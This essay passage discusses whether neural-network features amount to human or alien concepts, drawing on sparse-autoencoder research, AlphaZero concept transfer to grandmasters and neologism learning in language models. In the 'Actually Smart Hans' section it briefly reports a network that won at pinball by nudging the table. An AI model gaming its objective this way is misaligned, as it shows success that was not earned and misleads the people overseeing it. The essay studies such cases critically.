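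Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) prove in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* that latents with identical directions can still be active on different inputs. Suppose a dictionary contains directions for blue, for square and for blue square, and that the last is the sum of the other two. An autoencoder can then rebuild the vector for a blue square with the first two latents, or with the third alone, in which case the blue latent is inactive even though the square is blue. Nelson and colleagues also show that this ambiguity nearly disappears under certain conditions, including that directions that occur together are distinct enough.

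Better methods may therefore converge on one set of features. Choi and colleagues developed a method that searches for the best combination of latents for each input, instead of calculating the latents' activity in one step. It recovered the features of their artificial data almost perfectly. On four small vision and language models, matched directions from different seeds had an average cosine of 0.84. This was only about 2% higher than the best earlier method's average, though the latents' activity agreed considerably better.

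But agreement between seeds doesn't settle how large the dictionary should be. With a dictionary of 3,072 latents for CLIP, a model trained on pictures and captions, the new method found a latent for golden retrievers. With 12,288 latents, it found six related ones, for things like fur, tails, muzzles and puppies. Two older kinds of autoencoder, which agreed less across seeds, kept almost the same golden retriever latent at both sizes.

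### Networks that have learned nothing

A latent can also get a good label without reflecting anything the network has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers and trained autoencoders on the resulting activations. Automatic labels often predicted the latents' activity about as well for the random networks as for the trained ones, especially in larger models.

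Even a random network usually starts from the same vector each time a given word occurs, so a latent can learn to recognise that word. When each occurrence of a word was given a new random vector, the labels did little better than chance. A latent labelled "coffee" might therefore pass a labelling test in a network that has learned nothing about coffee.

In the trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as we would expect if they represented more abstract things, but in the random models, latents in every layer mostly responded to one or a few tokens.

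*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested autoencoders in which one part kept its random starting values. When researchers used five latents at a time to detect a property, these autoencoders did only 3% to 8% worse than fully trained ones. So success at detection isn't strong evidence that training has found the network's own features.

Stability across seeds is a better test. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a version of GPT-2 with random weights, few latents recurred across seeds, although the latents' labels could still score well. The stable latents of the trained GPT-2 therefore depend on something the network learned. This is evidence against treating every decomposition as arbitrary, but it doesn't show that the stable latents are a complete or uniquely correct set.

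### The shapes that autoencoders assume

An autoencoder can also give stable results because it always searches for the same kind of feature. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) argues that each type of autoencoder has a built-in assumption about how a network arranges its concepts, and can miss concepts arranged differently. A standard latent has a flat boundary, so it can isolate a concept only if a flat boundary separates that concept from everything else. A Top-K autoencoder instead separates concepts by angle, and uses the same number of latents for every input.

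One test of this used clusters of points in a plane, each standing for a concept. A straight line could separate some clusters from the rest, but not others. On a separable cluster, the best latents of standard autoencoders reached a perfect F1 score of 1. On a cluster that no line could separate, they never exceeded about 0.5. A new design called SpaDE, whose latents respond to points near a stored example, scored 1 on both.

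They also made clusters that varied in 6, 14, 30, 62 or 126 dimensions. Top-K autoencoders explained 80% of the variation within a cluster only when they could use more latents than the cluster had dimensions. A single setting therefore suits both simple and complicated concepts only if it allows far more latents than the simple ones need.

These artificial tests show which kinds of concepts an autoencoder can miss, but not how often real networks contain them. The designs also differed on a real vision model, where SpaDE had latents that perfectly matched a few categories, including French horns and petrol pumps. But using SpaDE replaces one assumption about shape with another, because SpaDE assumes that concepts lie at a distance from each other.

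### Days arranged in a circle

Some concepts seem to form curved shapes, which researchers call manifolds. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) ran Llama 3.1 on sentences that differed mainly in the day of the week, and found that the activation vectors for the days formed a ring. Colours formed a curved, bowl-like surface, with hue running around it. When Bhalla and colleagues moved the activation gradually from the centre of the Wednesday vectors to the centre of the Thursday vectors, the probabilities of the model's answers also changed gradually, so the shape affects what the model does.

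An autoencoder can represent a ring in two tidy ways. In one, which the researchers call capture, a small group of latents gives positions along fixed axes, like coordinates on a map. In the other, which they call tiling, each latent covers one part of the ring, such as Tuesday. Both can rebuild the vectors well, but only tiling gives a latent that somebody would label "Tuesday". With capture, Tuesday is a position that the group of latents gives together.

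Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of autoencoder on Llama and studied how they represent concepts whose activations form a shape, such as a ring. An autoencoder can use a few latents that together span the whole shape, or many latents that each cover part of it. All five types mixed these approaches. Many overlapping latents covered each shape, and rebuilding it took far more latents than the shape had dimensions. For years, some latents were active every ten years, following the last digit, while others indicated the decade. The researchers suggest that this explains some of the disagreement between autoencoders trained with different random seeds, since latents can divide up a ring in many equally good ways.

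For such concepts, the choice between latents does seem arbitrary. But the ring isn't arbitrary, and the days keep the same order around it whichever latents describe it. The researchers recovered some shapes, including those for colour and temperature, by grouping latents according to which tended to be active together and which excluded each other. They regard this as a workaround, because a latent that belongs to several shapes can spoil the grouping.

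### Whether identity needs a single decomposition

The argument against identity depends on the assumption that a network must have one correct set of features before any of them can be a concept. Williams and colleagues reject the search for a single true decomposition. Biologists study ecosystems, organisms and cells, and none of these is the only correct way to divide up living things. A network could likewise have both a feature for golden retrievers and features for their tails and fur. Williams and colleagues conclude that feature splitting needn't be a defect, and that researchers should judge a decomposition by how well it helps them explain, predict and change what a network does.

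People's concepts can be divided finely or coarsely too. Someone can have the concepts ANIMAL, DOG and POODLE, and this doesn't make us doubt that there is a fact about whether they have DOG. But people normally keep a general concept when they learn more specific ones. Someone who learns to recognise a retriever's muzzle still has the concept GOLDEN RETRIEVER. In the larger CLIP dictionary, the six specific latents replaced the general one. We can't tell from the dictionaries alone whether the larger one left out a feature that the network has or the smaller one combined several features into one latent.

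How later layers use the network's activity might settle whether it has one correct set of features. If they respond to golden retrievers in the same way whether the picture shows a tail or a muzzle, this would be evidence for a general feature. Different autoencoders produce different decompositions, but they are trained to rebuild activity, not to find the parts that later layers use. The claim that nothing in the network favours one decomposition is therefore still unproven. For the days of the week, however, a test of what later layers use might favour the whole ring over any particular set of latents.

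A latent can approximately match a human concept even if the network has no single correct set of features. If a latent has a precision of 0.75 for coffee, that remains true whatever other autoencoders find. But that figure describes one latent in one dictionary, not the accuracy of the network's own concept of coffee. Researchers could report how the match varies with the random seed and the size of the dictionary, instead of reporting only the best match.

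They could also compare people with the parts of the result that don't depend on the dictionary, such as the distances between Llama's activation vectors for the days, which are the same whichever latents describe them. If people judge neighbouring days to be the most similar, the ring resembles their concepts in that respect, even if no latent means "Tuesday". An identity theorist could say that the concept TUESDAY is a region of the ring, but would then have to say where the region ends. Llama's answers change gradually between Wednesday and Thursday, so there is no obvious boundary, though ordinary text may rarely put the model in those intermediate states.

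## Features for which people have no concept

A latent may have no fitting label because the latent is flawed, because the labelling method failed, or because the network represents something for which people have no concept. In the last case, the feature would be neither a human concept nor an approximation of one. It would be easy to overlook, because a labelling method will usually return the nearest human concept, even if it fits poorly.

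### Patterns that people don't notice

Early evidence came from image classifiers. In a well-known example that Boge discusses, a network recognised a photograph of a panda. After researchers added a faint pattern that looks like random noise, the network classified the photograph as a gibbon, with even higher confidence. People can hardly tell the two versions apart.

Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that the faint patterns behind such mistakes are useful, although the mistakes had seemed to show that networks rely on meaningless quirks of their training pictures. They altered pictures slightly so that a trained classifier put them in the wrong category, then gave each picture that wrong label, so a picture that was obviously of a dog might be labelled "cat". A new network trained only on these pictures did far better than chance on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs, so the faint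 patterns must carry real information about cats. The researchers called such features non-robust because small changes to a picture destroy them.

Boge accepts that these features may generalise well, but thinks it a stretch to say that the networks have alien concepts. If a police officer failed to recognise a wanted man because the man was wearing a little make-up, we would conclude that something was wrong with the officer, not that the officer had alien concepts.

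This comparison assumes that the change is as small for the network as it is for people. Two shades that look the same to a colour-blind person can look very different to someone else, who isn't confused when she treats them differently. So the fragility of the patterns doesn't show that the network lacks a concept. But Boge also requires a concept to be connected with other meaningful representations, and the experiment by Ilyas and colleagues connects the patterns only with category labels. The experiment is good evidence that networks have features people don't notice, but much weaker evidence that those features are concepts.

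### The Actually Smart Hans problem

Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to subtle cues from his trainer. Similarly, one network scored very well at a pinball video game by nudging the table, which would soon have ended the game on a real machine. Boge is more concerned about the opposite case, which he calls the Actually Smart Hans problem. In this case, a network succeeds because it has found scientifically valuable features that hold across a huge body of data, but researchers can't understand its success because they lack the necessary concepts.

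One of Boge's examples shows how much researchers depend on the concepts they already have. A network called SciNet learned to predict a pendulum's position. One of the three units in its narrowest layer tracked the damping of the swing, another tracked the spring constant, and the third was barely active. The researchers could see this because they already knew both quantities and plotted the units' activity against them. If a network learned something equally useful from quantum physics data, perhaps nobody would know what to plot the units' activity against.

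In the physics cases Boge describes, the features researchers could identify corresponded to concepts physicists already had. The Actually Smart Hans problem is therefore partly a prediction, though a reasonable one, since the most useful features of a large data set may not be ones people have already thought of.

### Searching for what nobody specified

Sparse autoencoders might help to find such features, because their training doesn't start from a list of concepts. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts*, argue that this is the best use of sparse autoencoders. Simpler methods usually work better when researchers start with a concept, as they must to detect whether a text mentions dogs or to make a model flatter its users less. Latents can't contain more information than the activation vectors they rebuild. But the simpler methods are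 less suited to listing candidates when nobody knows what to look for. Peng and colleagues give the example of finding which concepts in news headlines predict reader engagement.

The latents in that study included ones for protests, economic inequality and cats, which are all familiar concepts. Peng and colleagues call a concept "unknown" if nobody specified it beforehand, and they define concepts by descriptions in ordinary language. A latent for something nobody could describe would get a poor label, and researchers might well discard it.

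In *Concept frustration*, Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) look for signs that a set of human concepts is incomplete. They imagine someone who believes that the Earth is flat and describes every place by its distance from the North Pole and from the South Pole. This person expects that moving closer to one Pole always means moving away from the other. But the Earth is round, and someone who goes deep enough below the surface can get closer to both, which the person can't make sense of without the concept of depth.

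Parisini and colleagues' definition involves two known concepts and an unnamed direction in a network's activation space. Each of the three pairs scores +1 if its members tend to go together and −1 if they are opposed. The unnamed direction is frustrating if the product of the three scores is −1. In the example, the two distances are opposed to each other and both are opposed to depth, so the product is (−1)(−1)(−1) = −1. When they simulated the example, Parisini and colleagues could detect the frustration only by giving more weight to directions that affected the network's decision.

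They also tried the method on 28,000 headlines, some of them sarcastic. They treated two opposed concepts, positive and negative sentiment, as known and withheld a third, the intensity of the sentiment, which goes with both. A model that detected sarcasm from the two known concepts alone had higher frustration than one that also had the third. A test with pictures of gulls and terns gave a similar result, though both differences were only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.0488).

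In both tests, the missing concept was a human one that the researchers had left out, so the tests don't show that the method can find a concept nobody has. Frustration, a product of −1, is a reason to look for a missing concept, but it can occur without one. For example, cycling and swimming are both associated with fitness, yet people who cycle more may swim less. These relationships don't contradict each other, and no hidden concept is needed to explain them.

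### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

The best evidence that people can learn a concept from a network comes from chess. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, became stronger than any human player by playing against itself. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) showed that probes can recover many human chess concepts from its network, although it never saw a human game. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) found that in another strong chess model, human concepts such as control of the centre were readable with up to 85% accuracy in early layers, but only 50% to 65% in deeper ones. The paper describes the deeper representations as alien, but the drop could also mean that the deeper layers store familiar concepts in a form that is harder to read.

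Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched directly for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack. AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible continuations, so they compared the continuation it preferred with ones it rejected. For each candidate concept, they looked for a direction *v* in activation space, with as few non-zero numbers as possible, such that

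*v* · *z*⁺ₜ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ₜ at every step *t*.

Here *z*⁺ₜ and *z*⁻ₜ are the activation vectors after *t* moves of the preferred and the rejected continuation. The concept is thus something that the preferred line of play has more of throughout. (For plans that avoid something, they reversed the inequality.)

Candidates also had to be teachable and new. To test whether a concept was teachable, Schut and colleagues used an earlier version of AlphaZero as a student. This version chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the positions that exemplified the concept. They trained the student on some of these positions and tested it on the rest. The student learned more from these positions than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.

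To test for novelty, the researchers tried to rebuild each candidate vector *v* from directions found in AlphaZero's games and from the same number found in grandmasters' games. They kept *v* only if AlphaZero's directions always gave the smaller error. This eliminated 27.1% of the remaining candidates, leaving fewer than 2% of the original set. Because the test compares games, an idea that players know but rarely use might also have passed.

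Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then studied 13 of the concepts, three or four each. They first tried to solve a set of puzzles, then saw AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody gave them a name or description of any concept.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
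| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, they found AlphaZero's move in 25% of the puzzles before the lesson and 47% afterwards. They improved on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

The players may have learned something more general, such as looking for surprising moves. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility but think it less likely with players who always look for such moves. They could have tested it by showing unrelated positions from AlphaZero's games to other strong players, as they did with the student network, but they report no such comparison.

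One puzzle illustrates what there was to learn. A grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero took two moves to reach the same square, first putting the bishop where Black would want to chase it away with a pawn. The pawn's advance weakened the position of Black's king, which later justified giving up White's queen for two lesser pieces. Provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen are both familiar ideas, and Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't clear what this puzzle has in common with others for the same concept. So perhaps the players already had the component concepts and lacked only the combination. The combination would still be a new concept, at least on the classical theory, which treats most concepts as combinations of simpler ones.

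### New words for machine concepts

The grandmasters learned from examples, without words. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that people and models will generally need new words to communicate. They assume that even where a machine's concept seems to match ours, a closer look would reveal differences. For example, OpenAI found a unit that tracked whether a text was positive or negative. Hewitt and colleagues would call its concept sentiment with a subscript M, for "machine", as a reminder that it probably isn't quite what people mean by sentiment. New words can also combine with old ones, the way "house" combines with "boat" in "houseboat".

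One objection is that people can describe new ideas in existing words. Hewitt and colleagues concede that this may be possible for any concept, but reply that long descriptions are cumbersome. That is a good reason to coin words, but it doesn't support the claim in their title. If ordinary language can describe every machine concept, people can already think about all of them, however awkwardly.

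To create a word, researchers add it to a language model's vocabulary and train only the vector that represents it, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. In one experiment, they had the model Gemma score its own answers to many questions, then trained a new word to make high-scoring answers more likely than low-scoring ones. When they later asked for answers that were "extremely" the new word, Gemma gave those answers an average score of 3.8 out of 5, compared with 3.2 when they asked for "extremely not" the new word. The training hadn't included "not", so the new word had begun to combine with other words.

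Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested words for seven simple concepts, including flattery and short answers. They also asked the model what each word meant, then replaced the word with the model's description of it or a synonym and checked whether the answers changed in the same way. The table gives the change as a percentage of the difference between the model's usual answers and the training examples.

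| Concept | New word | Model's description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average of all seven | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The descriptions usually worked well, even though nobody had trained the model to describe the words. This gives some hope for the Actually Smart Hans problem, since people might be able to learn a feature from a network's description of it. But the description of the word for using "like" left out most of its effect.

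Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for the word that meant single-sentence answers. When Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma to "Give me a lack answer", the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. A different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, also gave much shorter answers. They call "lack" a machine-only synonym. The models use the word strangely, but it expresses brevity, a concept people already have.

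People had chosen all seven concepts. The same researchers came closer to a machine concept with a word for answers to which a stronger Gemini model would assign a higher probability. People can describe that property, but few could recognise an answer that has it.

Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, taught Mistral 7B one new word for short answers and another for answers suited to children. The word for child-friendly answers achieved 69% of the intended change, compared with 86% for an ordinary English instruction. The figure fell to 23% when both new words were in the same prompt. The model also made up words such as "poornessily", which it explained as making things easy to understand. Park and colleagues suspect that these were failed attempts to produce the new word, so they aren't evidence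 of a concept that people lack.

### Sharing a concept that nobody else has yet

Publicity requires only that different thinkers can have the same concept. The concept OXYGEN was public even when only one person had it. Likewise, a concept that only AlphaZero has is no counterexample to publicity if others can learn it. Those others needn't be human. The patterns that Ilyas and colleagues studied passed from one network to another, and people may never learn to see them.

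It is harder to tell whether a person has learned the model's concept or only something close to it. In one position from the chess study, most players would continue an attack on the king, but AlphaZero moves its queen away and regroups on the other side of the board. A grandmaster who had learned only to prefer quiet moves to tempting attacks would also choose this move. To distinguish the two, researchers could test positions in which a quiet move looks attractive but the concept doesn't apply. They could also weaken the direction *v* inside AlphaZero and see whether its choices change in exactly the positions where the grandmaster thinks the concept matters.

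No number of tests would rule out every substitute, but the same is true when one person teaches another. We accept that a pupil has learned what a pin is in chess after enough right answers in varied cases. On a similarity account, this is enough as long as any remaining difference doesn't matter for the purpose. If exact identity is required, the evidence will always fall short of proof, for people as well as for machines.

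Externalists can allow that people acquire a network's concept much more easily. Putnam could think about elms without being able to recognise one, because he relied on people who could. Researchers who used Gemma's word for good answers, and meant by it whatever the word means for Gemma, might share its concept in the same way, if Gemma has one. They would then have the concept but almost no conception to go with it. This wouldn't solve the Actually Smart Hans problem, because researchers still wouldn't understand why the network succeeds.

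### Concept or artefact

A latent that nobody can label is often best explained as an artefact of the method that produced it, since autoencoders with different random seeds find different latents, and even networks with random weights can have latents that seem meaningful. Hewitt and colleagues, who argue for new words, mention a similar finding about methods that highlight which parts of an input mattered to a network. Neither people nor standard measures could tell the results for a trained network from those for an untrained one. Hewitt's group suggests that the results may be the same, or that the measures can't capture the machine's concepts. But if researchers could always choose the second explanation, no failure would count against the claim that a network has concepts we lack.

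That claim therefore needs evidence of its own, and the chess study provides some. The directions that survived its tests helped a student network choose better moves in positions it hadn't seen, and Schut and colleagues say that a random direction wouldn't have helped. An artefact of the search method would be unlikely to do this. But a feature can also be an artefact of the data. Boge points out that particle physicists often train networks on simulated collisions, which can contain patterns that real ones don't. A feature for such a pattern could appear with every random seed, affect the network's output and be easy to teach to another network. Researchers would discover the mistake only by testing the feature on real collisions.
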